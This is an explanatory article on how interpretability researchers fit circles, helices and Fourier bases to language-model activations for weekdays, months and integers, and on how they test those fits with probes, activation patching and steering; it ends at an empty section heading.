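# Fitting circles, helices and Fourier bases to neural network activations labelled by a known quantity

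## What does it mean to fit a shape to activations?

Fitting a shape to activations means measuring how closely the numbers inside a neural network follow a simple curve as a known quantity changes. Interpretability researchers feed a language model many texts that mention the quantity, such as a weekday, and record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each text. They then use regression to fit the curve. For weekdays the usual candidate is a circle, because the week repeats. For integers it is a helix, which repeats at fixed steps while it climbs. Most of this work on language models dates from 2024 or later, but the statistics are much older, and the idea of looking for circles came from small networks that only did arithmetic.

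### From a sentence to a labelled set

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total after layer l as

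h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. The activation for "Tuesday" varies with the layer and the surrounding sentence.

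To study weekdays, a researcher needs many activations with known days attached, which templates can supply. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 sentences like "On Tuesday, she missed her train" and put each of the seven days into each one, making 140 prompts. They recorded the activation at the weekday's token, at one chosen layer, which gave 140 vectors, each with a known value called its label. They then averaged the 20 vectors for each day to get seven label averages, which many papers call centroids. Each average is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

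Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each sentence. It also discards the spread, so seven tight clusters and seven wide, overlapping clouds can have identical averages.

A prompt can have more than one label. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Each has a starting day, a number of days and an answer, any of which could be the label. The researcher chooses the label, and the token and layer at which to record activations.

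### The statistical tools

Activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most studies begin with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Projecting the points onto the first two directions gives a two-dimensional plot. PCA doesn't use the labels, but a researcher can colour the points by weekday afterwards to see whether they fall into order. If the activations vary more between sentences than between days, the leading directions will reflect the differences between sentences.

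Linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others and picks the weights that make the squared error smallest. The usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the fit) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than the mean scores 0. On data not used for fitting, the score can fall below 0.

Such held-out data matter because a flexible fit can succeed on noise. With 4,096 adjustable weights and only 140 activations, a regression can usually match any target exactly, including random labels. Engels and colleagues therefore reduced their activations to five principal components before fitting. The choice of held-out data determines what the test shows. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, illustrate this with brain recordings of people looking at cats and dogs. Success on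 new recordings of the same pictures doesn't show that a classifier can tell cats from dogs in general. Testing that requires pictures of different animals. For weekdays, holding out some sentences tests whether the fit survives a change of wording, while holding out Thursday altogether is a harder test of whether a shape fitted to the other six days predicts where Thursday lies.

### Two directions of fitting

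If we code the days as numbers, from Monday as a = 0 to Sunday as a = 6, we can fit a regression from the label to the activation or from the activation to the label. Neuroscientists have long called the first encoding and the second decoding. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on both. Machine learning researchers usually call a decoding fit a probe.

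The encoding fit predicts the activation:

h(a) ≈ C·B(a)

B(a) is a short list of functions of the label. C is a matrix that the regression fills in, with one column for each function, so each column is a direction in activation space. For a weekday circle, B(a) holds a constant, a cosine and a sine, and the formula becomes

h(a) ≈ c₀ + c₁·cos(2πa/7) + c₂·sin(2πa/7)

Here c₀ is the centre, while c₁ and c₂ fix the plane and the size. When each day has equal weight, c₁ is 2/7 times the sum, over the seven days, of each day's average times the cosine of its angle, and c₂ is the same with the sine. The procedure doesn't require c₁ and c₂ to be equal in length or perpendicular, so the fitted "circle" may be an ellipse, even a very flat one.

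The decoding fit predicts functions of the label from an activation x:

P·x ≈ target(a)

For a weekday circle, the target is the pair [cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)], which is about (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday (a = 1). P is a matrix with two rows, one for each coordinate. A fit with this target is called a circular probe.

Encoding and decoding fits can give very different scores on the same data. Suppose that the weekday accounts for 5% of the variance among the 140 activations and the choice of sentence accounts for the rest. An encoding fit can then score at most 0.05, even if the weekday averages lie exactly on a circle, because no function of the day can predict differences between sentences. The same fit could score close to 1 on the seven weekday averages. A decoding fit could also score close to 1 on the individual activations, because P can select directions that the choice of sentence does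 not affect. An R-squared is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the fit was encoding or decoding and whether the data were averages.

This freedom makes the weights of the decoding fit hard to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder with two inputs, one that carries information about the picture and one that contains only noise. Because the noise in the two inputs is correlated, the best decoder gives the uninformative input a large negative weight, which cancels the noise in the other. By the same reasoning, the rows of P need not point along the plane in which the weekdays lie. The columns of C describe that plane more directly.

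In both fits, the researcher chooses the shape beforehand, through B in the encoding fit and through the target in the decoding fit. Regression then finds the best position, size and orientation for that shape. The score may be poor, but regression cannot return a different shape.

### The candidate shapes

The shapes that recur in this literature can be written as functions of the label, and they differ only in which terms B(a) contains besides the constant. T is the period, the change in the label after which a wave repeats.

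| Shape | Functions in B(a) | What it implies for weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a | Monday and Sunday lie at opposite ends |
| Circle | cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) | With T = 7, Sunday and Monday are neighbours |
| Helix | a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) | The days go round while drifting in one direction |
| Several circles | One cosine and sine for each of several periods | T = 7 with T = 3.5 adds a second loop that the week goes round twice |
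| Generalized helix | a, with one cosine and sine for each period | Several loops and a drift |
| Smooth curve | Pieces of cubic polynomial, joined without kinks | The curve can pass through all seven averages |

A Fourier basis is a set of cosines and sines with different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described integers with a straight line plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, nine functions in all. They also fitted rival bases, such as powers of the label (a, a², a³ and so on). These comparisons need to account for the number of functions in each basis, because adding a function never worsens a regression's fit to the data it was fitted on.

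For the smooth curve, Gupta and colleagues used a periodic cubic spline, a chain of cubic pieces whose last piece joins the first. By construction, it passes through all seven weekday averages and interpolates between them. Researchers often call such a curve a representation manifold, meaning the curve or surface that a model's activations trace as the represented quantity varies.

### Interventions and unlabelled methods

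A good score shows that a researcher can recover the weekday from the activation, but not that the model's later layers use that information. Barez and colleagues list inferring the second from the first among the inappropriate uses of probes. To test for use, researchers change the activation and observe the output.

Activation patching means replacing an activation while the model runs. For example, a researcher could run a model on "Two days from Monday is" and, at one layer, overwrite the vector at "Monday" with the one recorded for "Friday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the Friday vector encoded the day. To test a fit, the researcher instead writes in the fitted vector C·B(a) for Friday. Any effect must then come from what the fit captured.

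Papers usually measure the effect of an intervention with a logit difference, but they define that difference in different ways. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, before the scores become probabilities. Engels and colleagues subtract the score of the answer they want to induce from the score of the original answer, so a strong intervention gives a negative number. Kantamneni and Tegmark subtract the desired answer's score before patching from its score after patching, so a strong intervention gives a positive number.

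Steering moves an activation instead of swapping it for another. In the simplest case, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv. With a fitted curve, the researcher can also move the activation along the curve, for instance to the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

All of this requires the researcher to know in advance which quantity to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns from a large body of activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Its training balances two costs, the error in rebuilding the activation and the amount of dictionary it uses:

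‖h − D·z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the dictionary, z lists how strongly each direction is active, and λ sets the penalty for using directions. The training uses no weekday labels and does not assume a circle. But each dictionary entry is a single direction, so a circle can only appear as a group of entries, which a person or another algorithm has to find.

### Where the circle came from

The circle hypothesis began with networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. For example, 5 + 3 = 1 modulo 7. Adding days to a weekday is also addition modulo 7.

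Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained small networks on such sums, representing each number by an embedding, a vector adjusted during training. Plotted along their first two principal components, the embeddings formed no pattern at the start of training but settled into a circle as the network began to solve problems left out of the training data. The paper explains why structure forms in the simpler case of ordinary addition, using a model that adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder. Since 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 have the same answer, a decoder that maps different inputs to different outputs can get both right only if the two sums of embeddings are equal. With enough constraints of this kind, the only possible arrangement is a straight line, E_k = a + k·b.

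Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed how a network can calculate with circles. Theirs was a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with a single layer, which learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. Its embeddings turned each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, so that each frequency gave the numbers a circle of its own. The middle of the network combined these by the school identity

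cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to adding two angles. The score for each possible answer c then followed cos(w(a+b−c)), which peaks where c is the right answer. Five frequencies did nearly all the work. When the researchers removed them, performance dropped to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies it improved slightly.

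*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) later reported that embeddings usually formed a circle, but that some networks learned lines or looping curves instead, and that not all networks with circles calculated by adding angles. According to the review in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), two different mechanisms can coexist in one network. Theorists are still studying why training produces circles at all, which is the central question of *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026).

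Engels and colleagues took their weekday and month prompts from this line of research, but language models are much harder to study. Nanda and colleagues could examine all 113 input values in a network trained on a single task. Their Fourier analysis included every frequency and could have described any pattern, so finding the signal concentrated in a handful of frequencies was a discovery about the network. Someone who fits a circle to weekdays has only seven values, in a model that represents many other things, and chooses the cosine and sine before running the regression.

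So a high R-squared for a weekday circle doesn't show how much of the circle the fitting procedure would have produced whatever the activations looked like, or whether the model uses the circle to work out that two days after Monday is Wednesday.

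## How is a circle fitted to weekdays and months?

Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the weekdays using a regression, the circular probe, which finds a plane in which the days lie roughly on a circle. They then tested whether a model's answers depended on the circle by moving the model's activation to another day's place on it and checking whether the answer changed to match. Their paper appeared online in May 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and several 2026 papers have re-examined its results.

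### The two tasks

The 49 weekday prompts, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", combine twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2, and took each model's highest-scoring day or month as its answer.

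| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although its activations also contain circles of weekdays and months, so having the circle is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic. Llama and Mistral could do it when the problem was phrased in weekdays or months, but they reached only trivial accuracy on the same arithmetic written as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

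Mistral missed every weekday problem with a duration of seven days, and 13 of its 18 wrong answers were one day too early. Llama's errors depended on the starting day. It missed 11 of the 14 problems that start on Thursday or Friday, and in nine of those 11 it answered Tuesday. If Llama worked by rotating by the correct angle from the starting day, it should do about equally well from every starting day.

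The model's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with questions like "what day is three days after Friday?" The model got 92% of the weekday problems and 82% of the month problems right. Its accuracy fell to 41% when the same weekday problems asked for the day of a deadline.

### Fitting the probe

For each prompt, Engels and colleagues recorded every layer's activation at the token for the starting day, α, and used α as the label. Because "Two" comes before "Monday" in the sentence, the activation at "Monday" can also carry information about the duration, so each weekday has seven different activations per layer, one for each duration.

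Plots of the first two principal components show the days or months in a ring at many layers, but not all. Much of the straight-line structure in the plots comes from the duration. The probe uses the first five components, so it can find a circle that lies outside the first two. It would still miss a circle in directions of very low variance.

Let W be the matrix that turns an activation x of 4,096 numbers into its five components. The probe P is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and the regression chooses its ten weights to minimise

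Σ_j ‖P·W·x_j − circle(α_j)‖²

The sum runs over the prompts j, and circle(α) is the target pair [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)], with 12 in place of 7 for months. The seven weekday targets are:

| Day | α | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
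| Saturday | 5 | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The objective splits into two ordinary regressions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, each with five weights and 49 examples. Coding Monday as 0 is arbitrary, because starting the count on Sunday would rotate all the targets and the best P by the same angle without changing the squared error. The order of the days does matter, because it determines which days are neighbours.

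A probe with five inputs has only seven distinct targets to fit, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for a circle. One check is to train the probe on six days and test it on the seventh. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) did this with a sine-wave probe on the models' embeddings of the days, and decoding accuracy was high in all the models. Engels and colleagues kept all seven days in the fit and relied on the intervention instead.

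### Writing Thursday over Monday

The intervention replaces the activation at the starting day's token with

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ·P⁺·(circle(α′) − P·W·x̄)

Here α′ is the target day and x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts. P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a pair of coordinates back into five components. Of all the sets of five that P maps to the given pair, it picks the shortest. Wᵀ then converts the five components into a vector of 4,096 numbers. (The published formula subtracts x̄ itself, a list of 4,096 numbers, from a pair of coordinates, which is impossible. The version above subtracts the probe's output for x̄.)

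Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is", whose right answer is Wednesday, and let the target be Thursday. Monday's ideal point is (1.00, 0.00) and Thursday's is (−0.90, 0.43). The seven targets average to (0, 0), so the probe's output for x̄ should be close to that. If it is exactly (0, 0), the formula adds

−0.90·p₁ + 0.43·p₂

to the average activation, where p₁ and p₂ are the two columns of P⁺ after conversion by Wᵀ. Applying the probe to the result gives (−0.90, 0.43) again, because the pseudoinverse undoes P on any pair of coordinates. The model then carries on from this layer with the new vector in Monday's place. The token "Two" still has its own activation, so if the later layers take the day from the new vector, the answer should become Saturday.

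The researchers compute Thursday's point from its label alone, without copying anything from a run on a Thursday prompt. Their formula starts from the average activation and keeps nothing of the original, because the model may also represent the day in other parts of the activation, and leftover information about Monday could interfere with the new Thursday. The vector for Thursday is therefore the same whichever day and duration the prompt contains.

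This way of writing has the same weakness as decoding fits, whose weights need not point along the plane of the days. The vector for Thursday gives the right probe output by construction, but it may not be close to any activation the model produces for a real Thursday.

### What the intervention changed

Engels and colleagues paired each of the 49 weekday problems with the six other starting days, for 49 × 6 = 294 runs per layer, and each of the 144 month problems with the eleven other starting months, for 144 × 11 = 1,584 runs per layer. They measured the logit difference, which in the example is Wednesday's logit minus Saturday's. A successful intervention makes this difference negative.

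They compared the circle with three baselines. The first replaced only the five principal components of the activation with those from a prompt that named the target day. The second replaced the whole activation at that token with the one from the target prompt, which sets a rough upper limit on the effect of any patch there. The third replaced the whole activation with its average.

In early layers, the circle intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. It usually had a stronger effect than replacing five components. The evidence was clearer for weekdays than for months. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference on weekdays was −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the old one.

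Average ablation guards against the possibility that erasing Monday alone produces this effect. If the activation no longer depends on the day, and no other token has yet received information about the day, the model gives the same scores whichever day the prompt named. Each pair of answers enters the average twice, with opposite signs, so the total is zero. A clearly negative average therefore has to come from the point on the circle.

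The comparison with the five components is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in what they erase as well as in what they write. The circle intervention does better with only two coordinates, but it also erases the rest of the activation. The five-component patch leaves the rest in place, where traces of Monday may survive. A fairer comparison would write the five components and set the rest to the average.

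The error bars treat the 294 values as independent, although the method writes only seven different vectors at any layer. For a given duration, runs with the same target day should get almost the same scores in early layers, whatever the original day.

The effect fades at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. After that, changing the vector at "Monday" has little effect. The fitted probe is also specific to its layer. When the researchers fitted it at Mistral's layer 8 and used it at layer 6, the average logit difference was 0.029, which is practically no effect. A plane derived from a sparse autoencoder, without labels, kept much more of its effect when moved between the same layers.

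The experiment establishes that the subspace is sufficient, because a vector built from two coordinates can make the model answer as if the prompt had named another day. The role of the circular shape is less certain, although Engels and colleagues summed up the result on their conference poster as "Yes, the circle is causal!" The runs used only seven points at each layer, and none of the baselines put the days in a different order or along a line. If the five components separate the days well, a probe with scrambled targets might also produce vectors that change the answer correctly.

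How the model does the addition also remains unclear. The intervention acts on the starting day before the model combines it with the duration, so a model that rotated around a circle would respond in the same way as one that converted Thursday into the number 4 and added 2.

### Inside and outside the circle

To find out how the model uses the plane, Engels and colleagues also wrote in points that don't correspond to any day. They replaced circle(α′) in the formula with

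[r·cos θ, r·sin θ]

and varied the radius r from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle θ over 100 equal steps. The circle itself is at r = 1, so the grid covers the disc inside it and a ring of the same width outside. At each point, for several durations, they recorded which day got the highest score from Mistral when they intervened at layer 5.

They concluded that the angle encodes the day of the week. On this reading, a point at Monday's angle acts as Monday whether it lies at half the radius or twice the radius, so the plane divides into seven wedges, one for each day. When the duration increases by one day, the answer in every wedge changes to the next day.

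Slices of this kind do not require the model to keep track of an angle. Suppose that the later layers compare the point with seven fixed directions, one for each day, and give day k the score

r·cos(θ − 2πk/7)

The day with the nearest angle then gets the highest score, at any radius above zero. Recording only the top answer makes it even harder to tell a continuous angle from seven separate categories, because it hides any gradual change within a slice.

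Gupta and colleagues made a similar sweep in 2026 with a more sensitive measure. They laid a grid of 56 angles and 17 radii, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius, over the weekday disc at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. At each point, they measured how much a small change in the layer 2 activation altered the activation at layer 28. The response was weakest near the seven days and stronger between them, and the seven zones of weak response extended outwards from the ring like spokes. This agrees with the 2024 finding that a day keeps its identity as the radius grows. The pattern fits seven separate states better than a continuous variable, whereas Engels and colleagues had found signs of continuity when they added "very early" or "very late" before the day.

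Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also tested paths through the inside of the circle. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped the activations at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B by the answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the group averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed from each day to the next in order, while on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Across their tasks, which also included months, letters and ages, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely near the middle of the line than any one answer of the right kind.

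That would not happen if only the angle on the disc mattered. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday's ideal point to Thursday's is at about (0.05, 0.22), which is 77° round the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answer would still pass through both days on the way. The two experiments used different models, layers and tokens, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the slices in Mistral's early layers may not hold elsewhere.

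### A second circle for the answer

The circular probe describes the starting day. Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle representing the answer at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces that answer. Principal components didn't reveal one, because the starting day and the duration accounted for much of the variation in the activations there.

They therefore used an encoding fit, regressing the activations on a separate indicator for each starting day and each duration and subtracting the prediction. Every answer occurs exactly once with each starting day and exactly once with each duration, as in a Latin square. Any pattern that depends only on the answer is therefore uncorrelated with patterns that depend only on the starting day or only on the duration, so the subtraction leaves it intact. At layer 25 of Mistral, the answers formed a clear circle in weekday order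 in the first two principal components of the residual. They took this as a sign that the model might add by trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

Feucht and colleagues retrained the circular probe on Llama-3.1-8B, again with five principal components. The probe recovered a circle throughout the layers at the starting day's token, but at the last token it could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. Interventions showed that the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18, so the researchers concluded that the calculation at layer 18 doesn't rely on a circle of days or months.

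The probe's failure at layer 18 is weak evidence by itself. In Mistral, the circle of answers appeared only after the researchers subtracted the starting day and the duration, and a probe restricted to the top five components could miss such a circle for the same reason. The paper's interventions are stronger evidence, and they indicate that for "six months after August" Llama first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and turns 14 into February only in later layers.

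## How is a helix fitted to the integers?

If Llama answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, its representation of integers matters more for that question than its circular representation of months. Integers need a different shape from weekdays, because 47 has the same last digit as 37 but is also ten larger. The generalized helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in February 2025 represents size with a straight line and repeating properties, such as the last digit, with several circles.

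"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests three open models on all 10,000 additions of two integers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and all three did worse on larger numbers. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's.

The GPT-J prompt for 47 and 25 is "Output ONLY a number. 47+25=". The activation comes from the token for the first number, a, which is also the label. An activation in GPT-J depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at 47 can't depend on 25. Each layer therefore gives exactly 100 vectors, one for each value of a, with no differences in wording to average out. However, the fit only describes integers in prompts with this wording.

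### The evidence for a line and circles

To look for repetition, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the integers 0 to 359 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. In numerical order, the activations give a sequence of 360 values for each of the 4,096 dimensions. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each sequence repeats at each period. The average over all dimensions had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 matches the cycle of the last digit, and a period of 2 separates even from odd. The distances between pairs of activations also showed a clear pattern with period 10.

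The linear part of the helix came from PCA. Over the whole range, the first principal component jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. Between 0 and 99, the component is close to a straight line in a. The distance between two activations also grows with the difference between their numbers, proportionally from 0 to 9 and more slowly from 0 to 99. Circles alone would not give that result, because the activations would return to their starting point after a full period.

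Kantamneni and Tegmark included the fourth period, 100, both because the spectrum was strong at long periods and because people write numbers in base 10. A transform of 360 values measures only periods equal to 360 divided by a whole number, such as 120 and 90, so it did not measure 100 itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of the long periods, where a straight line or a jump also adds strength.

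Other periods may belong on the list. Feucht and colleagues fitted a sine probe and a cosine probe for each period from 1 to 150, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of prompts like "6+8=". The probes reliably recovered the sum at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Even a line that fits very well would be a poor basis for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's activations and got an R-squared of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers along this line, counting a sum as correct when the result landed nearest to the correct answer's position on the line. For answers below 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were correct, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The line fails because the integers are only 1 apart. If the score refers to predicting the integer, an R-squared of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough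 to confuse 47 with 48 or 49.

### Nine functions of a number

For k periods, the helix uses the functions

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

and the fit assumes that h_a, the activation for the number a, is approximately C·B(a). With one period, this is an ordinary helix, shaped like a coiled spring. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, B(a) has nine entries, and the four circles share a single line.

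To compute B(47), take the remainder of 47 after division by each period and turn it into an angle. For period 10 the remainder is 7, which is seven tenths of a full turn, or 252°. For period 5 the remainder is 2, or 144°. For period 2 it is 1, or 180°, and for period 100 it is 47, or 169.2°. The cosines and sines of these angles fill the list:

B(47) = [47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19]

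Two other numbers show what each part contributes:

| Function | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 47 | 48 | 57 |
| Cosine, sine for T = 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Cosine, sine for T = 5 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Cosine, sine for T = 10 | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Cosine, sine for T = 100 | −0.98, 0.19 | −0.99, 0.13 | −0.90, −0.43 |

The short-period circles separate 47 from 48 sharply, while the line and the period-100 circle barely change. The short-period circles depend only on the last digit, so they are identical for 47 and 57, and only the line and the period-100 circle distinguish those two numbers.

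The ninth function, the sine for period 2, is sin(πa), which is zero for every integer a, so it adds nothing to the fit. The "circle" for period 2 is therefore just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. For this reason, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used only the cosine for period 2 when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations closer to ideal circles in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*.

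### From 100 activations to a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first reduced the activations at each layer to 100 principal components, which makes the regression smaller. This loses no information, because 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions around their mean. Engels and colleagues kept only five components, which discarded a great deal.

The regression then chooses a matrix C_PCA, with 100 rows and nine columns, to minimise

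Σ_a ‖PCA(h_a) − C_PCA·B(a)‖²

A separate regression fits each of the 100 components, with nine weights and 100 examples. Reversing the PCA turns C_PCA into C, which has 4,096 rows, so each column of C is the direction in the model's activation space for one function in B(a). For example, the column for the cosine of period 2 is roughly half the difference between the average activation for even integers and the average for odd integers.

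The published formula has no constant term. The cosines and sines don't need one, because standard PCA subtracts the mean activation and each cosine and sine averages zero over 0 to 99. But the values of a average 49.5, so anyone repeating the fit should either centre a or add a constant.

In the fit to the input of GPT-J's first layer, the columns for longer periods were generally larger, and most of the columns were nearly at right angles to each other. The exception was the pair for the line and the sine of period 100. These two functions are correlated regardless of the model. Over the integers 0 to 99, their correlation is −0.78, so the sine can account for about 61% of the line's variance, and the regression can't cleanly separate their contributions.

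To plot the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark multiplied each activation by the pseudoinverse C†, which converts its 4,096 numbers into the nine coordinates of B(a). If the helix fitted perfectly, the activation at 47 would give [47, −1, …], apart from the unused sine. For each period, they plotted the cosine coordinate against the sine coordinate, coloured the numbers by their remainder on division by the period, and marked the mean of each colour. For the output of GPT-J's first layer, the means for periods 5 and 10 form rings in numerical order, and the numbers from 0 to 99 go once round the ring for period 100. A fifth plot shows the linear coordinate.

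The regression fits the nine columns to the cosines and sines, and C† discards any part of the activation outside their span. The rings in these pictures would therefore look the same even if a number's activation had a large component that the helix doesn't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead based their argument on whether the model could still add when the fitted vector replaced the real one.

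### Replacing 47 with its fitted version

Suppose the clean prompt is "47+25=", whose answer is 72, and the corrupted prompt is "31+25=", whose answer is 56. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites the activation at "31" with C·B(47), and records how much the logit for 72 rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts at each layer, using only problems the model could solve.

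They ran this test on the helix fit and four other vectors. The full activation for 47 shows how much any patch at that token could achieve. The PCA baseline keeps as many of the activation's first principal components as the helix has functions. The circle fit omits the helix's linear term, and the polynomial fit replaces the sines and cosines with powers of a, up to a⁹ for the largest version.

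Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried smaller helices with one, two or three of the four periods, and for each size kept the combination with the highest average score. These were period 100 alone, then 10 and 100, then 5, 10 and 100. Because they chose these combinations by the same score that they report, the smaller helices have a slight advantage over PCA and the polynomial, which involved no such choice. The full helix doesn't have this advantage, since there is only one way to take all four periods.

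On addition, the full helix scored 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles alone scored 6.83, PCA 6.13 and the polynomial 3.09. Scores rose sharply from the first layer's input to the second's, which is consistent with earlier evidence that GPT-J does important processing of numbers in its first layer.

The first nine principal components reproduce these 100 activations with the smallest squared error possible for any nine directions, because PCA minimises that error. The helix therefore loses at least as much of the activation as PCA does, but what it keeps is more useful for addition. PCA would have ranked above the helix on R-squared.

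The degree-nine polynomial scores low because it can change direction at most eight times between 0 and 99, so it can't follow a pattern that repeats every two, five or ten integers. Its failure shows that the model needs the short periods to add. The small gap between the circles and the full helix is weaker evidence about whether the model needs the line, because the sine of period 100 already approximates most of it.

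The helix and the circles also beat the other fits at most sizes in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the results held in GPT-J for the second number, b. The helix had no effect on the answers when it was fitted to the integers in a random order, but it still affected them when a fifth of the integers were left out of the fit.

### Six tasks

Addition might be a special case, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the full helix to GPT-J's activations on five other tasks. To keep the answers whole numbers, they tested subtraction of 23 only on the numbers 23 to 99 and multiplication by 1.5 only on even numbers. Each score in the table is the fit's highest at any layer.

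| Task | GPT-J accuracy | Full activation | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 80.5% | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 89.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 97.8% | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 80.0% | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 95.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
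| Solve x − a = 0 | 95.6% | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On subtraction, which resembles addition, the helix recovers 95% of the full activation's effect. It recovers less than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The gap is small for the equation, and the table gives no error bars. But on multiplication the helix recovers 66% and PCA 85%, so the activation must contain something useful for multiplying that the helix doesn't capture.

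The polynomial does exactly as well as the helix on integer division. The answer depends mostly on how large a is, and a smooth curve can represent size without the short periods. Which shape looks best therefore depends partly on the task.

The modulo 2 row is weak evidence for any shape. The whole effect is small, and the helix, the circles and PCA all score higher than the real activation. The polynomial also scores 0.88 out of 0.98 although it can't alternate between even and odd, so most of the measured effect must come from something other than a direct signal of evenness.

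Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the table suggested that numerical representations may contain additional structure that helical fits don't capture. They remained confident that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, because removing its directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. It is unclear what the missing structure is. The periods 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues later recovered are one candidate, but adding another circle to the fit would help only if the missing structure repeats.

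### A circle for each digit

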